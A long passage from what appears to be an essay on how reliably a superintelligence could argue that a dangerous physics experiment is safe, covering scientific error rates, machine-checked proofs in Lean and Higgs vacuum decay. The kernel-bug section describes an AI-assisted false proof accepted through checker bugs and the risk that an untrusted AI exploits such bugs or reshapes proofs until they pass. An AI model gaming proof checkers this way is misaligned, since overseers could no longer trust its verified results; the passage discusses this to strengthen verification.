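Ord and colleagues based their estimate of P(not-A) on retractions. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Journals retract only papers with serious flaws that somebody notices, so Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

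This is reasonable for biomedical papers, except that only 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. The rest don't show how often honest researchers make mistakes. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that physics might have a lower error rate than more applied sciences.

"Probing the Improbable" estimates that people make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. The paper starts from hospital drug charts, where about 1 to 2% of doses were wrong even though patients' lives could depend on them. It assumes that people who estimate risks make fewer mistakes, because they are better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but not many orders of magnitude fewer. Longer calculations go wrong much more often. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in around 88% of them. A bug in a standard search routine in the programming language Java went unnoticed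 for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very long lists.

Johnson used two figures from Ord and colleagues to estimate that the LHC's safety assessment has a one in 10 to one in 100 chance of being in error. The one in 100 is the top of the retraction range. The one in 10 comes from a study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that, according to Johnson, found flawed statistics in one in 10 articles. But Ord and colleagues had written that about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, not 11% of the articles, and that most of the flaws were rounding and copying errors. One in 10 might be a fair estimate of the chance that a safety report contains some mistake, but it is probably too high for the chance that its argument fails.

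Repeated measurements in physics provide more direct evidence. When several laboratories measure the same quantity, how often their results should disagree by a given amount can be calculated from their stated uncertainties. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that physicists had often understated their uncertainty about constants such as the speed of light. *Not Normal* (David Bailey, 2017) analysed 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and other fields, and found that disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more common than if errors followed a bell curve. Stated uncertainties are therefore least trustworthy for rare, large errors, which matter most in a safety argument.

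Mathematics papers contain errors too, even though proofs don't depend on measurements. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) went through 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman, an unusually careful reader, had written of mathematics papers. In 28 of them, a third, Bergman had reported an incorrect statement that the paper's author believed, and in 11 of those a result was false. Two of the false theorems relied on results from other papers that Bergman had also found to be wrong. Lamport warned that these figures come from one reviewer in one branch of algebra, and that he had to judge which mistakes were only typos.

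### Wrong proofs of true claims

Branwen concludes from a large collection of anecdotes that wrong proofs of true claims are much more common than wrong proofs of false ones. German publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct David Hilbert's collected papers before printing them. The work took her three years, but she repaired every paper except one without major changes to the theorems. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it reviewed were true, but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Branwen suggests that mathematicians have developed a good sense of what is true before they can prove it.

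If safety arguments are like mathematical proofs in this respect, most of the flawed ones still reach the right conclusion, and a high P(not-A) is less alarming than it looks. However, mathematicians develop their sense of which claims are true by finding out which of their guesses were right, and physicists have had no such feedback on experiments that could destroy the planet.

Lamport's figures support only a weaker version of Branwen's claim. Bergman reported false results in 11 of the 28 papers with errors and none in the other 17. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists many theorems that turned out to be false. One, from 1961, was widely known and used before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002. In October 2026, Axiom Math, an AI company, gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims connected with the classification of finite simple groups. Bernstein was collecting errors,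 so the list cannot show how common they are, but false theorems are clearly still a problem.

The Jacobian conjecture is harder to classify. It concerns polynomial functions that move the points of a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches or squashes the space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, the function can be reversed, so no two points end up in the same place. Ott-Heinrich Keller claimed to have proved it in 1939, and several well-known mathematicians later published or accepted wrong proofs.

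In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). The counterexample is a function that sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), which anyone with the formula can check by hand.

The false proofs that Branwen describes were for two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open, so they may turn out to be wrong proofs of a true claim. Any claimed proof for three or more dimensions is now known to be a wrong proof of a false claim, which is worse. Nobody could have known that until July, and a mathematician who believed the conjecture would have counted those proofs as harmless. Harmless errors may seem more common than they are because some claims haven't been settled yet.

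### Which rate applies to a superintelligence?

These error rates range from one in 16,000 for retracted papers to around 88% for spreadsheets, partly because they measure different things. The definition of a flaw affects both factors in the floor, P(not-A) and P(X given not-A). If any incorrect statement makes an argument flawed, P(not-A) might be a third, but P(X given not-A) would be very small, because most incorrect statements don't affect whether the experiment is safe. If only an error that ruins the case for safety counts, P(not-A) is lower and P(X given not-A) is higher. Taking P(not-A) from the first definition and P(X given not-A) from the second would greatly overstate the risk.

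Even with a fixed definition, the same argument belongs to many groups, each with its own error rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The LHC's safety report, for example, is a physics paper, a long chain of calculations, and a defence of a machine by people who worked for the laboratory that built it. The most relevant group is probably other collider safety arguments, but there are only a handful of these. Critics found mistakes or gaps in several of them, although neither RHIC nor the LHC has caused a disaster.

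A superintelligence would not belong to any of these groups. The rates for wrong doses and copying errors come from people who get tired and distracted, so there is little reason to apply them to a machine. But a superintelligence might write far longer arguments. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, a million-step argument would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

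It is more useful to ask whether better reasoning would have prevented past errors. It would have helped with lithium-7. Los Alamos based its July 1954 estimate mostly on measurements that already existed, and came within 8% of the modern value. A superintelligence with the same measurements could probably have made that estimate before the Castle Bravo test in March, although this correction alone would not have fixed the prediction for the test.

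LA-602 had a different problem: nobody had measured how nitrogen nuclei react with each other at the relevant energies. A superintelligence would have had to work this out from an incomplete theory of the nucleus or assume the worst, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did. Published error rates don't separate mistakes in reasoning from missing evidence, so we can't use them to estimate how much of P(not-A) would remain for a superintelligence.

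## Calculation errors: how far machine-checked proof can go

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. It does roughly what the physicist asked Richard Hamming to do, which was to check the arithmetic but not the physics. It cannot check whether the argument describes the world, so it protects only against calculation errors, though it does that very well. A superintelligence would presumably use something like it.

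### How a proof assistant works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and others include Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light.

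Lean checks proofs by checking types. A type is a kind of object, such as a whole number or a real number, and programmers use types to catch mistakes like dividing a number by a word. Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

Suppose a safety argument contains a proof, f, that no collision below a certain energy E can start a vacuum bubble, and another proof, p, that the collider runs below E. Applying f to p gives a proof that the collider cannot start a bubble. To check this step, the computer only has to confirm that p has the type that f accepts, which doesn't depend on what energy means. If p only proved that the collider runs below 2E, the types would not match and the computer would reject the step.

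Someone first writes the statement in Lean's language. A person or an AI then builds the proof, usually with programs called tactics that fill in routine steps. The tactics produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks this term, so nobody has to trust the tactics. The user can then have Lean list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof depends on. The list also shows whether anyone has left a gap marked to fill in later.

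This largely removes the extra risk of very long arguments, because the kernel checks the millionth step as carefully as the first.

Until recently, formalizing a long argument took too much work for most purposes. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, and that the formal proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. A superintelligence could presumably formalize every calculation in a safety report.

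Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof would still have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means, that the proof checker's kernel has no relevant bugs, that the hardware ran it correctly, and that the axioms do not contradict each other.

### A false theorem about Higgs fields

In 2006 four physicists published a theorem about the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model that doubles its set of Higgs fields. The model's potential is a formula that gives an energy for every possible setting of these fields. The theorem gave a test for whether the potential is bounded from below. If it is not, the energy can fall without limit, and there is no lowest-energy vacuum.

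The paper became a standard reference. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add that paper's results to Physlib, a library of formalized physics. He chose the paper because he expected the work to be easy and an error to be unlikely, but he found that its main theorem was false.

To see why, write r for the overall strength of the fields and k for their direction, a list of three numbers (k₁, k₂, k₃) that describes how the fields are arranged relative to each other. The potential is then:

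V = r × J₂(k) + r² × J₄(k)

J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. According to the 2006 paper, V is bounded from below if, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This condition guarantees that V has a lowest value along each direction, but not that it has one over all directions together.

If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value along a direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). Tooby-Smith found a potential with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². For directions at a small angle θ from the one with k₁ = 1, with k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, J₂ is about −θ and J₄ is about θ⁴/4, so the lowest value is about −1/θ². This is about −100 at an angle of 0.1 radians and about −10,000 at 0.01 radians. At exactly zero, J₂ and J₄ both vanish and V stays at zero. Every direction therefore passes the 2006 test, but the energy has no lower limit.

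Tooby-Smith does not expect the error to affect later results much. It arises only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the J₄ term, for which the paper's conclusions still hold. He was more worried about how many other physics papers would fail, since this was one of the first research papers in the field that anyone had tried to formalize. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate. But a safety argument about vacuum decay might well rely on a theorem like this one, which physicists had used for twenty years without noticing that it was false.

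### Whether the formal statement is the right one

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog Xena, gives a simple example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The post presents a short Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that was too weak would be more dangerous, because the proof might succeed and people would think it established more than it did.

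Something similar happened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI. According to the post, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

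Even a short statement can depend on very long definitions. Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding the theorem requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully, and suggests that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that the statement is not false, but the statement could still be too weak.

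In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal proof then does not show that the written one is correct. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also argue that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do in every case.

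If the formal statement of a safety argument is right, a valid formal proof establishes it, even if the written proof took a different route or was wrong. But the statement still has to be translated faithfully, and for a doomsday experiment it would have to define the fields, the particles and the apparatus. A superintelligence could test these definitions by proving simple consequences that ought to follow from them, such as the known mass of a particle. This would catch many slips, but not a definition that faithfully copied a wrong description of the apparatus, which would be a model error.

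### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. In March 2026, an AI-assisted search found seven in Rocq. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have long believed this, but nobody had proved it.

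The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains why. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept what the disproof had put there. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Lean's developers produced a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July.

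The Collatz proof exploited both bugs. If each checker accepted one false proof in 10,000 at random, both would accept the same one only once in 100 million, but we can't infer much from those odds about what a deliberate search can find. De Moura reported that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The Lean manual treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and recommends stricter checks for them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. A superintelligence would be far better than current agents at finding such bugs. If it honestly wanted to know whether its calculation was right, a proof assistant would be an excellent check on its mistakes. People who did not trust the superintelligence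 would have less reason to be reassured by the same result, because it might have exploited a bug to get it.

### Many kernels or a smaller one

Lean's developers added the missing check and also fixed other mistakes in the kernel, which Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had found using an AI specialized in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught every one of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them.

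Using many kernels helps because programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same bugs, so a false proof would have to exploit a different bug in each. This protection fails when the kernels share a design, which is an example of common-cause failure. Lean4lean, one of the additional kernels, had copied the official kernel's method for handling the kind of definition involved in the Collatz case, including the bug.

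Another of the new kernels, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. This assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The proof also does not cover the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a separate compiler, and to prove that the translated version uses the same checking method.

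Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, would rather have less to check, and argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel contains too much. Simpler systems start from a few logical principles and derive complicated kinds of definition from them outside the kernel, where mistakes cannot create a contradiction. Paulson also doubts the value of a second checker, and writes that he knows of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed.

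Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the mistakes Selsam found. This partly answers Paulson, although Selsam had gone looking for those mistakes, and nobody had published a false proof that relied on them. A superintelligence could combine the two approaches by checking its proof with several small kernels, each with its own proof of correctness.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of these checkers came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is exactly one half. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read in a day.

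By the next day, the *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, had certified the proof as correct. The communities first used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll had described that statement about twenty months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the new proof.

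Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves. The community exported the raw proof to a file that could not run hidden code, and several checkers accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists times for two of them, about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process one of the definitions, but the current version accepted the whole proof.

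Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and also found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels he used accepted the shorter version.

Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true mainly because computers have checked the proof. Similarly, a superintelligence could give people good reason to trust a calculation that none of them could follow. But people would probably find it much harder to agree on a formal statement that an experiment is safe. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line of Lean and uses definitions that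 experts had already checked, but a safety statement would be longer and would need definitions that they had not checked.

### Hardware faults

Even a perfect kernel can give the wrong answer if a stray particle changes a bit in the computer's memory. John von Neumann showed in 1956 that duplicating unreliable parts and taking majority votes can produce a reliable machine, provided that each part fails rarely enough.

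Suppose a random fault gives each run of a checker a one in a thousand chance of reaching the wrong verdict, and that the runs are independent. With three runs, the majority is wrong only if at least two runs are wrong. If p is the chance of a wrong verdict in one run, the chance of this is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

The chance falls to about 10⁻⁸ with five runs, 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ with seven, and 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ with nine. Each additional pair of runs reduces it by a factor of about 300, so the risk falls exponentially with the number of runs, while the computation required rises only in proportion.

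Accepting a proof only if every run accepts it reduces the risk further. This rule may reject a good proof, but that only means running the checker again, whereas accepting a bad one could be disastrous. If each run has at most a 10⁻³ chance of accepting a bad proof, the chance that four independent runs all accept it is at most 10⁻¹².

None of this helps if every machine has the same fault. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Repeating one of those divisions on a thousand affected Pentiums would have produced the same wrong answer every time. Running the checkers on processors of different designs would reduce this risk, but the reduction is much harder to calculate.

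### Can the axioms be trusted?

If a system's axioms contradict each other, they imply every statement, including that a dangerous experiment is safe. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, treat objects as equal when they are equivalent in some chosen respect, and choose an object from any nonempty type. Lean's rules for building types are also assumptions.

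Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how far anyone can justify such a system. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list. This is true no matter who uses the system, so even a superintelligence would have to assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove in order to prove that logic consistent. That is why con-leche's proof of correctness has to assume that set theory is consistent.

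*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes how much Lean's logic assumes. Earlier work had shown that the logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent with the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

A calculation about a particle collider probably doesn't need axioms this strong. It could use weaker ones, which would be safer because any contradiction that follows from them would also follow from the stronger ones. For a finite calculation, consistency is also enough to guarantee the right answer. Suppose a consistent system proved that a certain program outputs a number below 10⁻²⁰, but the program really outputs a larger one. Each step of the program can also be proved in the system, so the system would also prove that the output is larger, which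 would make it inconsistent.

Some doubt about the axioms will always remain, but it probably matters little here. Mathematicians have used axiomatic set theory for more than a century, and nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC. Even if one exists, a proof about a collider written in good faith would be unlikely to depend on it.

### The ledger after machine checking

Suppose that all these methods together reduce the chance of a calculation error from 10⁻³ to an illustrative 10⁻¹².

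| Kind of error | Chance of the error | Chance of disaster if it occurs | Contribution to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Model | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Theory | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of them | about 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The floor falls only from three in a million to two in a million, the same as if there were no calculation errors. A figure of 10⁻¹² is reasonable for random hardware faults, but probably too optimistic for calculation errors as a whole. After the bugs of 2026, nobody could justify such a low figure for kernels, and a mistake in the formal statement may be even more likely. But this barely changes the result, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a calculation error would add only one in a billion to the floor.

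Nearly all of the remaining chance that the safety argument is wrong comes from model and theory errors, which a proof assistant cannot detect. If Lord Kelvin had formalized his calculation of the Earth's age in Lean without mathematical mistakes, Lean would have accepted it, even though his estimate was far too low.

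## Model errors: from the laws of physics to one particular experiment

A machine-checked proof can still describe the wrong experiment, just as the designers of Castle Bravo may have misdescribed the materials inside their bomb.

The argument that no technology could trigger the decay of the Higgs vacuum shows where this can happen. Physicists have worked out most of its steps in detail, and different steps can fail in different ways:

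| Step in the argument | Kind of error that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The Standard Model still holds far above the energies anyone has tested | Theory |
| The top quark has the mass that physicists think they have measured | Model |
| Left alone, the vacuum will last far longer than the present age of the universe | Calculation |
| Collisions of a few particles, and hot fireballs, almost never trigger decay | Calculation, or the model of the bubble |
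| No machine can produce the state of the Higgs field that would trigger decay | Model |
| Tiny black holes do not trigger decay | Model of the hole and its surroundings, or calculation |

The top quark's mass is a constant of nature, so it could also count as part of the theory. It is treated as part of the model here because Ord and colleagues treated the masses in their asteroid example that way.

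### Is the vacuum metastable?

To find out whether a lower-energy vacuum exists, physicists have to calculate the energy of the Higgs field at values far beyond any experiment. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, found that this energy becomes negative at about 5 × 10¹¹ GeV, roughly 40 million times the energy of a collision at the LHC. (A GeV is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass, and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.) Unknown particles with masses between those two energies could make the vacuum stable or allow it to decay in other ways.

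If the Standard Model holds, the answer depends mainly on the top quark, the heaviest known particle, which lowers the Higgs field's energy at high field values. Hiller and colleagues calculated that the vacuum is completely stable if the top quark's mass is below about 171.1 GeV. The official average from counting how often colliders produce top quarks is 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, 1.9 standard deviations above that limit. The average from reconstructing individual top quarks from their debris is 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, 5.1 standard deviations above it. A third average uses a different definition of mass, which has its own limit, and is only 0.7 standard deviations from it. The evidence for metastability therefore ranges from almost none to more than the five standard deviations physicists usually require to announce a discovery.

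Newer measurements haven't settled this. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) uses a slightly higher stability limit, 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. CMS, an LHC experiment, obtained a mass of 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV, on the stable side, but left out some effects that matter when top quarks move slowly. CMS estimated that including them would raise the result by about 1 GeV. A later analysis that allowed for top quarks briefly binding to their antiparticles gave 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV, about 2.6 standard deviations above the limit.

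Physicists also disagree about what the reconstruction method measures. They adjust the top quark's mass in a simulation until its output matches the data, so the result is a setting in the simulation. Some physicists think this setting is the mass that belongs in the stability calculation, with some added uncertainty. Others have found that the setting and that mass differ by 0.35 to 0.9 GeV, which is more than the measurement's quoted error.

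### How long the vacuum would last by itself

If the vacuum is metastable, it could decay on its own. *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) estimates its lifetime at 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95% confidence that it is more than 10⁶⁵ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Earlier calculations of the decay rate had a serious gap. At very high energies the Higgs field behaves almost the same way at every scale, so bubbles of every size contribute to the rate, and their contributions add up to infinity. Physicists had removed this infinity by dimensional analysis, which here meant cutting it off at a quantity with the right units. Andreassen and colleagues called this "a bit cavalier", given that "the fate of the universe is on the line".

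They removed one infinity by changing how they measured small disturbances of the bubble. The other came from stopping the calculation too early. Physicists usually calculate such rates as a series of corrections and expect each to be smaller than the one before. Here, the second term makes the total finite but is more important than the first, and the third is more important still. Andreassen and colleagues identified all the terms that mattered and found an exact formula for their sum.

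The figure differs between versions of the paper. Harvard University's *The Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* reports 10¹³⁹ years, from the journal version of March 2018, which is shorter by a factor of 10²². The Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Standard Model lifetime is slightly shorter* reports that physicists in Slovenia found a small error that had made an estimate of the lifetime 10,000 times too long. These discrepancies are large by ordinary standards, but they hardly matter when the lifetime is so long.

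Errors in the measurements have much larger effects. Andreassen and colleagues found that changing the top quark's mass by its margin of error could make the decay rate 10¹⁹⁸ times higher or 10³⁶⁴ times lower. Uncertainty in the strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds quarks together, has almost as large an effect. They estimated that the next set of corrections to the bubble calculation would change the rate by a factor of only about 100. Better theory could still help with converting measured masses into the quantities used in the calculation, where the uncertainty could raise the rate by a factor of 10¹²⁵.

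### The right arrangement of 500 joules

A long natural lifetime doesn't show that an experiment is safe, because an experiment might push the field over the barrier. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, found that this would require the field to exceed the value at the top of the barrier, which he put at about 10¹⁰ GeV, over a region large enough for the bubble to grow instead of shrinking.

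The minimum energy is about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. It is proportional to the height of the barrier, so the higher barrier that Hiller and colleagues found would raise it to roughly 20,000 joules, or about five food calories. Either amount is easy to supply, so the safety argument has to show that nothing can put the energy into the right form, which is about 1,000 Higgs particles overlapping in step, like the light waves in a laser, in a region billions of times smaller than a proton.

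Two particles could in principle collide with enough energy, but they would have to turn into about 1,000 particles in exactly this state. Strumia estimated that the probability falls exponentially with the number of particles needed. With an exponent of about 1,000, the chance per collision would be around 10⁻⁴³⁴.

This figure depends on the model of the bubble. Earlier calculations treated its wall as very thin and found that the energy of the collision could reduce the exponent to about 16% of its normal value, which would raise the chance to roughly 10⁻⁷⁰. A Higgs bubble would have a thick wall, however, so Strumia tried some simple thick-walled shapes and found no reduction. He acknowledged that these shapes cannot capture the full problem. Both probabilities are negligible, but the assumption about the bubble's shape changes the result by more than 360 orders of magnitude.

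Some physicists had suggested that high-energy collisions might easily produce large numbers of Higgs particles, which they called "Higgsplosion". Strumia argued that this prediction comes from using an approximation where it no longer works, and cited a more complete calculation in which the suppression remains. Colliding many particles to make a hot fireball doesn't make decay likely either. The heat gives the Higgs particles extra mass, which holds the field near its present value, and decay remains exponentially unlikely at any temperature.

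The remaining possibility is building the required state on purpose. In Strumia's simulations, a spherical wave of about 1,000 Higgs particles moving inwards triggers vacuum decay. He speculated about making such a wave with many separate colliders, each using muons, heavier relatives of the electron, at about 10⁹ GeV. Even at that energy, a Higgs particle would travel only about 0.0003 millimetres before decaying, and by his formula fewer than one muon encounter in 100 million would produce one. The forum essay *Destroying the universe* adds that each particle would have to be spread over the whole spherical shell, whereas ordinary collisions make particles in one place moving in one direction. Making up for this with more collisions would fill the region with debris.

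But there may be an easier way. Strumia updated his paper in 2026 with help from Claude and ChatGPT, and the current version describes a machine in which at least four electron beams cross at one point. All the electrons spin in the same direction relative to their motion. Their combined field would draw pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles out of the vacuum, trapping the particles and expelling the antiparticles. The trapped particles would stimulate the creation of more, as in a laser, so the Higgs field would grow until a bubble formed.

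In one simulation this took about 20 million electrons, each with millions of times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Their total energy was about 160 million joules, roughly the energy in five litres of petrol. Strumia chose favourable settings and left out heating and collisions between the electrons, so he would need a full computation to say whether the machine would work.

Nobody could build this machine today, but it shows how a safety argument can fail even if its mathematics is right. Suppose a superintelligence had formally proved that hot fireballs and collisions of a few particles are both safe. If someone then thought of the electron beams, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to them. Anyone who had assumed that it covered every possible machine would have made a model error.

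### Do tiny black holes trigger decay?

Black holes might also trigger decay, though physicists have disagreed about this for years. Black holes get hotter as they shrink, and the heat of a small one might push the Higgs field over the barrier. Burda, Gregory and Moss argued in 2015 that small black holes could make the Higgs vacuum decay, and Gregory reviewed the case in 2024. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (Geller and Telem, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis had concluded that black holes of up to a billion Planck masses, or about 20 kilograms, might destabilize the vacuum before they evaporated.

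Much of the dispute is about what surrounds the black hole. The simplest calculation treats the black hole and its surroundings as having the same temperature. The vacuum may then decay easily, but a real black hole radiates into much colder space. In 2021 Shkerin and Sibiryakov used simplified models to work out how to calculate decay around a black hole that only emits radiation. In 2022 Strumia also argued that the Higgs vacuum would still decay exponentially slowly.

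*False vacuum decay around black holes* (Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov, 2026) reports the calculation for both situations in ordinary three-dimensional space, using a simple substitute for the Higgs potential. When the surroundings were as hot as the black hole, the exponent that suppresses decay kept falling as the hole shrank. When the surroundings were cold, the exponent fell to about half its value in empty space, then rose again for the smallest holes. If the chance of decay in empty space were 10⁻⁴³⁴, this reduction would raise it to about 10⁻²²⁹, which is still too small to matter in practice.

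They explained that radiation from a small hole thins out quickly with distance, so even a very hot hole cannot easily heat a region large enough for a bubble. A proof assistant could verify both calculations, because it cannot check which surroundings a real black hole has.

Geller and Telem reached a similar conclusion by following the bubble's motion. A small hole can create a bubble whose wall moves outwards very fast, but they found that the wall quickly radiates its energy away, even when it at first seems certain to get over the barrier. The upper limit on the remaining energy scales with the cube of the hole's radius, so although smaller holes are hotter, they leave their bubbles with less energy. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also reports only a weak effect, with the suppression returning to its empty-space value for the smallest holes.

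The critics have the better argument because they describe the surroundings of a real black hole more accurately. However, their most detailed calculations use simplified potentials, and Geller and Telem considered only spherical bubbles and wrote that they had not excluded other ways of making them. *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (Hu, Kamada and Shkerin, 2026) covers an intermediate case, a black hole in surroundings at a different temperature, as in the early universe, but only in a two-dimensional model. Extending these results to real black holes and the real Higgs field still requires some judgement.

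### One author's estimate

*Destroying the universe*, published in July 2026, combines judgements like these to reach its 25% credence. It gives a 90% chance that the measured constants imply a metastable Higgs vacuum if the Standard Model holds, and an 80% chance that no new physics makes the vacuum stable, for a combined chance of about 70%.

If the Higgs vacuum is metastable, the author gives a 10% chance that a civilization could create the required state of many Higgs particles. The author also gives a 20% chance that tiny black holes trigger decay, and a 30% chance that a civilization could make suitable ones if they do. The two routes add up to 16%, close to the mean of 18.8% in the survey by Stone and colleagues, though the answers in that survey were sharply split. Multiplying 16% by 70% gives about 11%, which the essay rounds to 10%.

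The essay's other 16% comes from quantum gravity, which might allow the vacuum to decay without involving the Higgs field. The author gives an 80% chance that our vacuum is metastable in this sense and, if it is, a 20% chance that a civilization could trigger the decay, but calls the 20% a guess. More than half of the total therefore depends on a theory nobody has yet. The essay also leaves out Strumia's electron beams, which might raise the estimate for the Higgs vacuum.

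All these figures are for a civilization that is trying to destroy the universe. A superintelligence that wanted to run an experiment safely would only have to show that its own machine would not trigger decay, not that no machine ever could.

### From a theorem to a machine

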